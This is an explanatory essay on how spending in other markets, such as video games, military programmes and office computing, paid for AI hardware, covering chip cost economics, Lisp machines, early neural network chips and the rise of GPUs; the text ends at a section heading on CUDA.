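# Markets that pay for AI hardware, from video games to finance

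## How sales in one market can pay for computing used in another

Today's artificial intelligence (AI) runs on very large numbers of simple calculations. Training a model, which means fitting it to data, uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to users takes more. For most of the field's history, chip makers earned their money from customers who wanted to play video games, fill in spreadsheets, trade shares, simulate nuclear weapons or carry a mobile phone, and AI researchers bought chips that were already on sale. *Outside demand* is the money that people spend on computing for purposes other than AI. A *spillover* is whatever AI gains from the hardware, software and factories that this money pays for. Since about 2016, AI companies have become very large buyers themselves, and AI is now the largest market for the most advanced chips.

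The claim that other people's spending advanced AI is close to a truism when stated loosely, since somebody must have paid for the computers. It is worth testing only if it specifies how many chips must sell before a design is worth making, and whether AI researchers could have bought that many themselves.

### Why chips depend on volume

A company runs up a large bill before it sells the first copy of a new chip. It pays engineers to design the circuit and check it, buys design software and licences for ready-made parts, and orders a set of masks, the stencils through which a factory prints the circuit onto silicon. This fixed cost, F, is the same for a thousand chips as for a hundred million. After that, each copy costs a further amount c for silicon, packaging and testing. A company that makes N copies therefore has

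average cost per chip = F/N + c

Suppose the fixed cost F is $500 million and the cost of making each additional chip, c, is $100. A company that sells 100,000 chips has to recover $5,000 of fixed cost on each, so its average cost is $5,100 per chip. If it sells 10 million, it has to recover only $50 on each, and its average cost falls to $150. Now suppose that 9.9 million of those 10 million buyers play games and the other 100,000 are AI researchers. Because the players share the fixed cost, the researchers' chips cost $150 each to supply instead of $5,100. The players also benefit slightly, since their chips would cost about 50 cents more each to supply without the researchers.

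Price can differ from cost. A seller that can tell researchers from players may charge the researchers more and keep part of the spillover as profit. The researchers also have to accept the chip as designed, because any change that only they want adds a fixed cost that only 100,000 buyers would share.

Five hundred million dollars is a realistic figure for F at the top of the market, though estimates vary widely. People who spoke to Reuters said one new chip design for OpenAI could cost that much, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Wants to End Reliance on NVIDIA Chips*. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates $725 million for a fairly large chip at the 2-nanometre process node. (A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and a smaller number means more densely packed transistors.) About $314 million of that is for software and $154 million is for verification, which is checking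 the design before it is manufactured, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. The estimate assumes a company with no earlier designs to reuse, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. Few established chipmakers would meet that condition.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis think consultancies greatly overestimate the cost of designing chips. In *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, they reported working with start-ups that had produced chips at the older 7-nanometre node for $50 million to $75 million, including software. Even the lowest of these figures, $50 million, is significant in a small market. Spread over 100,000 chips, it adds $500 to each, while the highest estimate, $725 million, adds $7,250.

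Each further copy of a chip has a significant cost, c. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) relayed a rumoured price of $30,000 for a single 2-nanometre wafer, the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips. TSMC is a Taiwanese foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. Its wafer price has to recover the cost of the factory, which runs to tens of billions of dollars. Each customer's c therefore includes part of a second fixed cost, which all of the foundry's customers share.

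### The cycle of a general purpose technology

The formula treats N as given. Over several generations of chips it is not, because people buy more chips when chips are better, and chips get better when earlier sales have paid for the research. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described this loop in 1992. They gave the name *general purpose technology* to products, computers among them, that serve so many industries that the loop can run for decades. (The abbreviation, GPT, has since acquired another meaning.)

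*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes the history of the computer chip in these terms. Early electronic devices each served a single purpose. In 1969 the Japanese firm Busicom asked Intel, then a new company, for a calculator chip. Intel instead designed a processor that could run any program, including one that made it work as a calculator. It released the processor in 1971 as the 4004, the first commercial chip to contain a general-purpose processor.

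Military and space programmes could afford computers when they were expensive, and more industries bought them as the price fell. Each wave of buyers financed the next improvement. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories in the decade to 2017. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that processors improved about 400,000-fold between 1971 and 2017.

Industries join such a loop at different times. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models a technology that sectors adopt one after another, and uses the transistor to examine what distinguishes early adopters from late ones. Late adopters get a product that earlier ones have already paid to improve.

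A technology can also go the other way, from general to specialized, as electric motors did. Around 1918, Hamilton Beach sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that households could attach to various hand-driven appliances. If motors had improved as fast as chips later did, a single model might now drive every kitchen appliance. They improved more slowly, and blenders and hand-held fans now contain quite different motors. Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference between motors and chips to how fast performance per dollar rose. A general product that improves quickly soon overcomes a specialized one's initial advantage.

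For chips, that rate is called Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. People have always used the name loosely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that they apply it to both transistor density and chip speed, which rose together for a long time.

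Until around 2005, engineers could run smaller transistors faster without overheating the chip, a regularity called Dennard scaling. After it failed, transistors kept shrinking, but processors gained much less from it. In lecture slides, Thompson (2020) put the yearly improvement of microprocessors at 52% from 1994 to 2003, 23% from 2003 to 2011, 12% from 2011 to 2015 and 4% from 2015 to 2018. Growth in performance per dollar also slowed, from 48% a year in 2000–2004 to 8% a year in 2008–2013, according to a US government price index. At the earlier rate, a buyer gets fifty times as much performance for the same money after ten years, compared with about twice as much at the later rate.

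### When a specialised chip beats waiting

That slowdown changed the prospects of every chip built for one kind of work. Thompson and Spanuth modelled the choice as two ways of spending the same money. A buyer can purchase one specialised chip, which is S times as fast as today's general processor and stays that fast. Or the buyer can purchase a general processor, replace it after m years with a newer one, and carry on until the price of the specialised chip has run out, at time T. General processors improve by a fraction λ each year, so after t years they are exp(rt) times as fast as at the start, where r = ln(1 + λ). The specialised chip wins if it does more work over the whole period, and the two options tie when

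S = (exp(rT) − 1) / (rT)

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general processors between now and T, with today's speed as 1.

T depends on price. Thompson and Spanuth assume that either kind of chip costs the same amount c to manufacture, that the fixed cost of a general processor comes to about another c per unit (roughly true of Intel), and that both sellers add the same markup. The general processor then costs 2c and the specialised one F/N + c, so the money for one specialised chip lasts

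T = m × (F/N + c) / 2c

They set m at 4 years, c at $50 and F at $30 million, the cost of a specialised chip on an older node. Their figure for leading-edge technology, as of 2018, was $80 million. Solving for N gives the smallest production run at which specialisation pays. The volumes in the table are theirs, and the years of use come from the equation for T.

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed, general processors improving 48% a year | Implied years of use | Chips needed, general processors improving 8% a year | Implied years of use |
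|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

Thompson and Spanuth (2021) repeated the volumes for the 100-fold and twofold cases in a journal article with the same title. By their estimate, an application with a market of about 83,000 chips could justify its own design in the early 2000s only if that design was 100 times faster, but ten years later it needed to be only twice as fast.

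The exact volumes in these thresholds deserve little weight because they rest on unrealistic periods of use. At 15,000 units the specialised chip costs $2,050 and the general one $100, so the same money buys about twenty general processors in succession, each used for four years. Nobody keeps a chip for 82 years, and a buyer in a hurry would not purchase the twenty one after another. If the job splits up easily, the buyer can run all twenty at once, and the specialised chip, with its 100-fold speed advantage over one processor, is still about five times better on the first day. The direction of the result is more reliable. A one-time gain in speed lasts longer when the alternative improves slowly, so a smaller market can pay for it.

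Even the size of the shift is uncertain. The 8% comes from a price index whose calculation economists dispute, as Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge in a note. If general processors improved faster than that, the break-even volumes fell by less. A chip's manufacturing cost also matters as much as its design cost, because only the ratio of F to c enters the equations. To use invented figures again, a data-centre chip with an F of $500 million and a c of $5,000, competing with a general chip at $10,000, would need only a sixth of the volumes in the table. The largest AI companies now buy enough chips for such calculations to favour designing their own. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, reports that by August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was co-designing a chip to run them. It thus joined Amazon, Meta, OpenAI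 and Google.

Software raises the threshold because ordinary programs have to be rewritten to run on a specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that this costs $11 a line, which adds about $1 million to F for a program of 100,000 lines. For Microsoft Office, with some 45 million lines, it would add about $500 million, if Office could be rewritten this way at all.

Some users never reach the threshold, such as climate modellers, who are too few. Databases have many customers, but their work arrives unpredictably and much of it has to happen in order. For example, a bank that processed two $100 withdrawals from a $125 account in parallel would approve both. Thousands of small firms might together need enough chips but have no way to place a joint order. A cloud company can place the order for them and rent the chips out.

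A group that is too small to commission a chip can instead rewrite its methods to suit a specialised chip that a larger market has already paid for. Thompson and Spanuth describe the rise of modern neural networks this way. Researchers tried the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once and that people bought for drawing images, and found that it worked for them too. The work has to suit the chip, because specialised hardware helps most with calculations that can run side by side, arrive in a regular pattern, rarely need to access memory and still work with numbers that have few digits. Neural networks, unlike databases, are unusually easy to split into calculations that run side by side.

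Thompson and Spanuth also feared that the loop would break down. As users left for specialised chips, general processors would lose the sales that paid for their improvement and would improve more slowly, which would lead more users to leave. Many of the people they interviewed doubted that shrinking transistors beyond the 7-nanometre node would be worth the money. TSMC nonetheless began mass production at 2 nanometres in the last quarter of 2025 and planned to ramp up five factories for it in 2026 to meet demand from AI and other heavy computing, as TechNode reported in *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). General processors did start to improve more slowly, but transistors kept shrinking because other buyers took over paying for it.

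### Where the claim about AI comes from

The idea that AI could rely on other people's spending is older than the use of GPUs for neural networks. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Extending Moore's law, he expected the fastest computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. This forecast depended on somebody continuing to pay for faster hardware. Bostrom expected the computer industry to keep putting huge sums into each generation of hardware and software "as long as there is a competitive pressure and profits to be made".

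Bostrom asked whether people would choose to build a superintelligence, and he answered that every step toward it would be profitable. His argument is broader than a claim about demand from outside AI, because it counts profits from AI itself as well as from ordinary computing.

He also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose account bears more directly on outside demand. In the mid-1960s defence money gave AI researchers the use of $10 million machines. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, then $10,000 workstations, and in the 1990s personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Their budgets fell about as fast as computing became cheaper, so for decades they worked with roughly one million instructions per second. Then the budgets stopped falling while the cheap machines kept improving, to 10 million instructions per second in 1993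 and over 100 million in 1997. Office workers and households had paid for most of that gain, which a few AI laboratories could not have funded through their own purchases of personal computers.

Faster hardware did not produce general AI by itself. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, had passed his lower estimate, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had also allowed up to ten years for the computing power of a record-breaking supercomputer to become available to AI researchers.

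*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes what it would take to scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it in software, and sorts the necessary technologies by who would pay for them. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that computers develop "independently of any emulation goal", driven by mass-market forces and by the need for special high-performance hardware. Computer games, virtual reality, physics simulation and medical simulation also attract their own investment and revenue. Microscopy and computational neuroscience depend on research budgets and niche uses, which are smaller and less steady sources of money. A few tasks, such as handling large quantities of tissue blocks, have almost no other market, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought these were the most in need of support and the hardest to forecast.

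In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom described games, like computers, as a field that funds its own development. An emulated brain would need a simulated body and surroundings, and the games industry was already building these for its own customers. Sandberg and Bostrom did not make the different and stronger claim that players would pay for the processors on which researchers later trained neural networks. Supporting that claim requires evidence about particular chips and buyers.

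### What AI can inherit, and how to judge a case

The most obvious benefit one market can pass to another is a chip design. Once sales to game players have covered F, an AI researcher can buy the chip for little more than c, if AI needs the same kinds of calculations as games. Programming tools are a separate benefit, since a fast chip finds few users if hardly anyone can program it. Thompson and Spanuth give the example of CUDA, the programming language that the chip company Nvidia created for its GPUs. Before CUDA, nearly every computer already had a GPU, but only the most determined programmers had used one for anything but graphics. New users can share both designs and tools without leaving less for existing users.

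Even a chip designed only for AI, with nothing taken from gaming chips, can be made on production lines that phone buyers have paid for. The know-how behind those lines can serve any number of customers, but the lines can make only so many wafers, so in a shortage, making more phone chips leaves fewer wafers for AI. Finished machines are also limited. A researcher may borrow time on a supercomputer that a weapons laboratory needed, or buy a graphics card from a shop, but two people cannot use the same hour or the same card. Strong demand from other markets can therefore hold AI back for a year or two while also paying for the next generation of chips.

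To find out what a given market did for AI, one has to ask four things:

1. Who paid?
2. What did they ask the hardware to do?
3. What did AI take over: a design, tools, factory capacity or finished machines?
4. What would probably have happened without these buyers?

Company accounts are often strong evidence of who paid for hardware. But spending alone proves little about whether a market helped AI, because a rich market can fund hardware whose arithmetic is useless for neural networks. It also helps to specify what AI gained from a market, since AI chips may be made in a factory the market helped fund without being based on the chips it bought.

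The hardest question by far is what would have happened without video games. Another market that needed similar arithmetic might have paid for much the same chip. AI companies might have paid for it themselves some years later, once their own orders were large enough. Or researchers might have stayed with general processors and smaller networks, and never produced the results that later brought in those orders. Economists have tested demand pull, the thesis that larger markets cause faster invention, but averages over many products cannot show which of these outcomes would have occurred for one particular product.

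## Lisp machines and neural network chips: AI as its own customer, 1980 to 1995

Between about 1980 and 1995, a dozen or more companies designed computers and chips specifically for AI. They sold few of them, and most AI researchers ended up using machines designed for engineers and offices. This history gives some idea of what AI researchers gained by using hardware built for other customers.

### What a Lisp machine did in hardware

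Most AI programs of the early 1980s worked with symbols more than with numbers. An expert system, for example, applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists such as doctors. Researchers usually wrote these programs in Lisp, a language from the late 1950s that represents both programs and data as lists. Any item in a list can be a number, a word or another list. Lisp programs constantly create small lists and then stop using them.

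The computers of the 1970s ran Lisp programs badly. At the AI Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), many people shared one PDP-10. *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, by Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, describes fifteen researchers sharing a one-megahertz processor and two megabytes of memory. The PDP-10 also limited how much memory a Lisp program could use, because it packed the two addresses in each link of a list into one 36-bit word. That left 18 bits for each address, enough to number only 262,144 words of memory. In 1974 Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt set out to build a computer at the laboratory for one person at a time, with a processor that suited Lisp.

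The main innovation was the type tag. Each word of memory in the Symbolics 3600 had 32 bits of data and 4 more that mostly recorded what kind of data it was. When a program added two items, one circuit computed their sum as if both were integers while another read their tags. If both were integers, the processor kept the sum. Otherwise it switched to a slower routine that could handle other kinds of number or report an error (Moon, 1987, *Symbolics Architecture*). An ordinary processor needed extra instructions for the same check, so programmers often turned checking off to gain speed and risked undetected errors.

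The hardware also helped with garbage collection, which finds the objects a program no longer uses and frees their memory. Moon reports in *Garbage Collection in a Large Lisp System* that this was so slow that users of the 3600 and its predecessors often switched it off and worked until memory ran out and the system crashed. To shorten the delays, Symbolics had the 3600 copy the objects still in use to a new region of memory, a few at a time, while the program kept running. Because the program might read an address that still pointed to the old region, a special circuit checked every word read from memory. When it detected an old address, the machine moved the object and corrected the address before the program continued.

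The same circuit checked words as they were written to memory. Most objects fall out of use soon after a program creates them, so searching the newest ones frees the most memory for the least work. The circuit marked each page that received the address of a recent object, so the collector could skip the unmarked pages.

All this took little extra hardware. Moon estimated that tags added 10% to the number of memory chips and 4% to the number of processor chips, and that the address-checking circuit made up 2.3% of the processor. Having a separate processor design for a few thousand customers cost more.

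The gain in speed was modest. Moon compared a 3640, a model in the 3600 family, with a Motorola 68020, a mass-produced processor. To adjust for clock speed, he scaled the Motorola result down from 16 megahertz to 10. On that basis, the 3640 ran a Lisp test 2.1 times as fast, even though it was checking for errors and the Motorola chip was not. Without the adjustment, it was about 1.3 times as fast. On a Fortran test, a VAX minicomputer was 1.8 times as fast as the 3640. Moon warned readers not to take such figures very seriously, and he thought they understated what Lisp machines offered, since the machines' best software could not run on ordinary computers at all.

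### Symbolics and the cheaper workstation

Symbolics started in 1980 and shipped its first machine in 1981. Its competitors were Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), Texas Instruments and Xerox. In 1986 the market was worth about $200 million, and Symbolics had 58% of it.

Symbolics sold its Lisp machines mostly to universities and corporate laboratories. *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 study by Graylin, Kjolaas and other MIT students, traces much of the demand to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme known as Star Wars. Weinreb disputes this, but agrees that grants from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for many of the machines. On either account, the military paid for much of the hardware that AI researchers chose.

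Graylin and colleagues give the company's sales for the years in which the market turned:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product sales fell by 45% in two years. By 1988 manufacturers had installed only about 7,000 Lisp machines worldwide. Harvey Newquist, who edited the newsletter *AI Trends*, suggested there might be more Lisp machines than experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb calls that hyperbole, but Symbolics was clearly running out of new customers at its prices. A 3600-series system cost between $36,000 and $125,000 in 1988. Sun Microsystems sold a workstation, a powerful desktop computer for engineers, from $14,000. It ran Lisp well enough for development, along with a great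 deal of other software.

Sun and its rivals could charge so little partly because they bought their processors from companies with much larger markets. Weinreb writes that they "got to piggyback on the ever-faster, ever-cheaper CPU's" of Intel, Motorola and IBM. Programmers had also found better ways to run Lisp on such chips. A company called Gold Hill sold a $495 Lisp for the IBM PC, and by 1986 it had sold more than 6,000 copies, nearly as many as the total number of Lisp machines ever built.

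In January 1987 Moon, an engineer at Symbolics, wrote that conventional hardware would always be a couple of years ahead "because of the driving force of their larger market". He expected Symbolics to stay ahead in software instead. Moravec (1998) estimated in *Power and Presence* that computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, so a twofold advantage in speed equaled a year and a half of progress. Symbolics delivered the 3600 series about a year late and the next generation about two years late. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a specialized chip that is only twice as fast as a general processor has to sell about a million copies to break even when general processors improve by 48% a year.

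Moon also argued that the processor was usually less than a quarter of a system's cost, and that disk drives and power supplies cost the same in any machine. But Symbolics built its own monitors and ran its own factory, so it gave up the savings from other companies' production volume even on parts that had nothing to do with Lisp.

Graylin and colleagues blame Symbolics' failure chiefly on management. Researchers set the company's agenda, costs received little attention, and hardly any two employees agreed on its purpose. That probably explains some of the damage, but competitors under different managers did no better. LMI went bankrupt in 1987, Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989, and Texas Instruments discontinued its machine in 1991. In July 1991, Withington wrote from Symbolics in *The Lisp Machine* (1991) that "rumors of its death are greatly exaggerated". Symbolics filed for bankruptcy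 18 months later, and a court dismissed the case in May 1996, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (1996). By the end of the decade, an ordinary DEC Alpha processor could emulate a Symbolics chip in software about as fast as the chip itself ran.

### Chips for neural networks

As sales of Lisp machines fell, other companies were designing chips for neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that people write. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Engineers called one multiplication and addition a connection and rated chips by connections per second. For learning, which also changes the weights, they counted connection updates per second.

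Intel announced its Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network, or ETANN, in 1989. The chip stored each weight as electric charge and multiplied and added with analog circuits. It had 64 neurons and performed about 2 billion connections per second, according to WikiChip. It held 10,240 weights in two arrays, each with 4,096 ordinary weights and 1,024 bias weights, which shift a neuron's total up or down. At the stated speed, it could run through every weight nearly 200,000 times a second, far more often than most tasks required. A larger network needed several chips.

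The CNAPS chip from Adaptive Solutions, an American start-up, was digital and programmable. It was an inch square, with 11 million transistors and 80 small processors, some of them spares in case of manufacturing faults. In slides from 1991, Adaptive Solutions reported training a copy of NetTalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. NetTalk had 203 inputs, 64 neurons in the middle and 26 outputs, with 14,656 connections in all, too many for one ETANN. One CNAPS chip went through 76,700 training examples in six seconds, at 183 million connection updates per second. The company put the Cray 2, a leading supercomputer, at 7 million updates per second, so the same job would take it almost three minutes. These figures come from the company selling the chip, and the slides do not establish that the Cray's software was equally well tuned.

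Siemens built SYNAPSE-1 in Germany around a systolic array, a grid of processors through which data moves in step. Each processor multiplies, adds and passes the result to its neighbour. This reduces trips to memory and suits the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. Its designer, Ulrich Ramacher, presented SYNAPSE-1 as a general-purpose neurocomputer that could run many neural algorithms, in papers cited by *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (2017).

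None of these chips found a large market. SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, also lists designs from Texas Instruments, Philips, IBM and others. The many incompatible products divided an already small market, and buyers usually had to write new software for whichever one they chose. The uses were often unusual. For example, Holler's *A Neural-Network Audio Synthesizer* describes a musical instrument that used ETANN to generate sound for the composer David Tudor.

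Reading printed text had more commercial promise. Intel's digital successor to ETANN, the Ni1000, could recognise thousands of characters a second, compared with 10 to 100 for a personal computer, according to Tech Monitor. But a person scanning a few letters a day could wait for the slower machine, and a tenfold gap closes in about five years if ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months. Holler, who managed Intel's neural network products, co-wrote the 1993 article about Tudor's instrument and predicted in it that within a decade more neural networks would run in hardware than in software. Dedicated chips for neural networks reached large volumes only after web companies had built services that needed them.

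### Computers that governments paid for

A government can pay for a design that too few customers would buy. DARPA, for example, subsidised the development of the Connection Machine, made by Thinking Machines, a company co-founded by Danny Hillis of the MIT AI Laboratory. The second model, the CM-2, linked thousands of very simple processors in a grid. Several AI laboratories received versions with 4,096 processors.

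Moravec tried a Connection Machine in 1992. His robot program had to compare two maps that kept shifting against each other, and the processors spent most of their time exchanging data. After half a dozen attempts he got about 40 million instructions per second (MIPS), compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He described this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, in an exchange with the economist Hanson (1998), and added that other users had similar trouble and that the machines in AI laboratories stood mostly idle. Neural networks suited the design better. According to figures from Adaptive Solutions, a Connection Machine updated 40 million connections per second, nearly six times as many as the Cray 2. But most AI laboratories then worked on other problems. The next model, the CM-5, was more flexible but cost at least a few million dollars, too much for any AI project Moravec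 knew of. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

Japan's trade ministry funded the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992 to develop parallel computers for logic programming, in which a program states facts and rules and the machine derives conclusions. According to Graylin and colleagues, the project was no closer to human-like AI by the late 1980s than American work was. It may have helped American companies more than Japanese ones, because fear of falling behind Japan helped to justify American spending on AI, some of which went on Lisp machines.

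### Why AI researchers were stuck at one MIPS

Governments also bought the fastest general-purpose computers, but AI researchers could rarely use them. According to Moravec, the machines they did use stayed at about one MIPS between 1960 and 1990, because budgets per machine fell as fast as prices. He estimates that matching the edge and motion detection of a human retina would take 1,000 MIPS.

He attributes the stall to dilution, since laboratories bought many more machines, each cheaper. A researcher with her own Lisp machine, for example, had far more computing than one who shared a PDP-10 with fourteen colleagues. Total computing in AI therefore grew during the stall, although the size of the largest program one person could run hardly increased.

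Hanson asked why, if progress depended on the speed of each researcher's computer, the field had not dismissed most of its researchers and bought supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered that AI could not have bought a serious supercomputer even by pooling several decades of spending. Most of those machines were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories would have given the remaining 1% a hundred times as much computing, or about a seven-year lead. He guessed that the political reaction would also have cut funding by 90%.

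He then put rough numbers on the choice. Suppose 1,000 researchers cost $100,000 a year each, their computers cost the same amount, and computing halves in price every year. If human-level AI needs a million times the power of a workstation of the time, it arrives in year 20. With only ten researchers sharing the same computer budget, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because research depends on many trials and some luck. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete because it did not specify how many trials success would take or how much each would cost.

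### Weak methods or a small market

Hanson's other objection applies to the whole period. Many AI researchers believed that a lack of knowledge was holding their programs back, and faster hardware does not fix that. On this view, Lisp machines failed because the programs that ran on them were not good enough. Expert systems were certainly oversold, and Weinreb dates the backlash to around 1988.

The history of Lucid, a software company, supports this view. It employed programmers whom Symbolics had laid off to write a version of Lisp for ordinary workstations, and Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard agreed to distribute it. Lucid didn't design processors or run a factory, so it avoided most of the costs that ruined Symbolics. Its revenue still peaked at about $5 million. If expert systems had been as useful as their promoters claimed, cheap hardware should have brought Lisp many more users.

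Weak methods do not explain why the remaining users left Lisp machines for Suns, however. Symbolics' product sales were already falling in fiscal 1987, before the backlash that Weinreb describes. Patrick Winston, who directed the MIT laboratory, told Graylin and colleagues that the company had neglected the larger market for running finished AI programs and would probably have run into serious trouble even without the crash in AI. Better expert systems would have enlarged the market, but their buyers would still have seen that a Sun cost a fraction of the price. Symbolics would have needed a market many times larger to keep its own processor competitive.

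Neural networks are harder to judge because their weakness was partly due to the hardware. CNAPS trained NetTalk by backpropagation, which developers still use to train neural networks and which proved very powerful with enough computing and data. Expert systems also had decades of cheaper computing ahead of them, and they found steady uses in business but had no comparable success. More money for Lisp machines would therefore probably have made little difference to AI in the long run, but more for neural network chips might have helped, although researchers in 1991 also lacked the large collections of text and images used to train later networks.

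## Video games and the graphics processor

The companies that made neural network chips in the early 1990s had too few customers to keep improving them. Graphics chips do nearly the same arithmetic, and video games brought in far more customers for them. Players paid for more realistic pictures year after year, and by 2007 an ordinary graphics card contained more than a hundred small processors that researchers could program in a version of the common programming language C. University groups soon used these cards to train neural networks that would have taken months to train on a normal computer.

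### How a graphics card draws a scene

A three-dimensional game describes its world as triangles. A face or a stone wall consists of many small ones, and each corner, called a vertex, has a position in space. To draw one frame, the computer works through a series of steps known as the graphics pipeline:

1. It calculates where each vertex should appear on the screen. It does this by multiplying the position, written as four numbers, by a 4 × 4 table of numbers, which takes 16 multiplications.
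2. It finds the pixels, or dots on the screen, that each triangle covers.
3. For each of these pixels it looks up a colour in a texture, a flat picture (of brick, for example) that the game stretches over the triangle.
4. It adjusts the colour for the lighting, and discards it if a nearer triangle hides that spot.

In the early 1990s a home computer's main processor did all of this. In 1996 the company 3dfx, whose founders included former engineers of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics, began selling its Voodoo card. The Voodoo filled in the triangles and applied the textures, while the main processor still calculated the positions of the vertices. In 1999 Nvidia's GeForce 256 took over that calculation too, and Nvidia marketed it as the first GPU.

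These were fixed-function cards, meaning that their designers had wired each step into the silicon and a game could choose only among the settings provided. The cards were useless for almost anything but drawing. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021), in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, point out that real-time graphics takes a great deal of floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) and fast access to memory. Neural networks would later need both.

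### Small programs for every pixel

Fixed functions limited how games could look. From about 2001, cards let game developers replace some of the hardwired steps with their own short programs, called shaders. A vertex shader runs once for each vertex and a pixel shader once for each pixel. Developers could write shaders to make water ripple or metal shine.

Ian Buck began studying graphics cards at Stanford University in 2000 and later ran Nvidia's computing business. He told The Next Platform that early shaders had four or perhaps eight instructions, but ran on a million pixels sixty times a second. At eight instructions per pixel, even a very simple effect required 480 million instructions a second.

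A graphics processor can run the programs that colour each pixel side by side because no pixel's colour depends on another's. With twice as many transistors, a designer can therefore fit in twice as many small processors, and the chip can draw a scene about twice as fast. Ordinary processors could not use extra transistors as easily, since most of their programs run in sequence. They use much of their area to predict what a program will do next and to store data it may need again. This difference mattered more once single processors stopped getting much faster around 2005.

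### Why matrix multiplication suits the same chip

A neural network layer with n inputs and n neurons has n × n weights, arranged in a table, or matrix. To process one example, the chip has to fetch all n² weights from memory, and it uses each in a single multiplication. Fetching a number takes much longer than multiplying it, so the processors would be idle most of the time.

Processing n examples together changes this. The examples form a second n × n matrix, and the layer multiplies the two matrices. The answer contains n² numbers, each of which takes n multiplications:

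n² results × n multiplications = n³ multiplications

The two matrices contain only 2n² numbers, so the chip performs n/2 multiplications for each number it receives. With n = 1,000, it performs a billion multiplications on two million numbers, or 500 for each. The results are also independent, like pixels, so different processors can calculate them at the same time.

A graphics chip benefits from reusing numbers in matrix multiplication only if it keeps them close by. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, a game card from 2008, had 240 processors in groups of eight, and each group shared 16 kilobytes of very fast memory, according to *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009). The card's main memory delivered about 100 gigabytes a second, or 25 billion four-byte numbers. If a program used each number once, it could do at most 25 billion multiplications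 a second, however many processors the card had. If it instead copied a 32 × 32 block of each matrix into a group's fast memory, filling half the space, it could do 32,768 multiplications on 2,048 numbers, or 16 for each number it fetched. The main memory could then supply enough data for 400 billion multiplications a second, and the processors would become the limit.

Graphics has a similar pattern, because neighbouring pixels usually read neighbouring parts of the same texture. But data moves differently in graphics than in a neural network. A game sends most of its textures to the card in advance, and the card sends the finished picture straight to the screen, while a careless scientific program copies data back and forth at every step. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent copying data. They therefore kept all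 the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples in large batches.

### Multiplying matrices by drawing a rectangle

Before 2007, a programmer who wanted to use a graphics card for anything other than graphics had to write the task as if it were drawing a picture. Oh and Jung (2004) did this in *GPU implementation of neural networks* with a small network that found text in images. For each point, the network took the surrounding window of 11 × 11 pixels, passed it through hidden layers of 30 neurons, and classified the point as part of a letter or not.

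Oh and Jung, who worked at Soongsil University in Seoul, stored the weights as one texture and a large batch of inputs as another. They had the card draw a single rectangle that filled the screen. For the pixel in row i and column j, the pixel shader read row i of the first texture and column j of the second, multiplied the numbers in pairs and added the products. The resulting "colour" was one entry of the answer. A second drawing pass applied the function that turns each neuron's total into its output, and the resulting image became a texture for the next layer.

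On an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, a game card by Nvidia's main rival, the network ran about 20 times as fast as on the computer's main processor. Creating the textures took 88% of the card's time, leaving at most 12% for the arithmetic. Oh and Jung used the card only to run the network, which they had already trained. They chose a graphics card partly for economic reasons, since hardware designed for neural networks was expensive and took extra design work, while graphics cards were already on sale.

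### From Brook to CUDA

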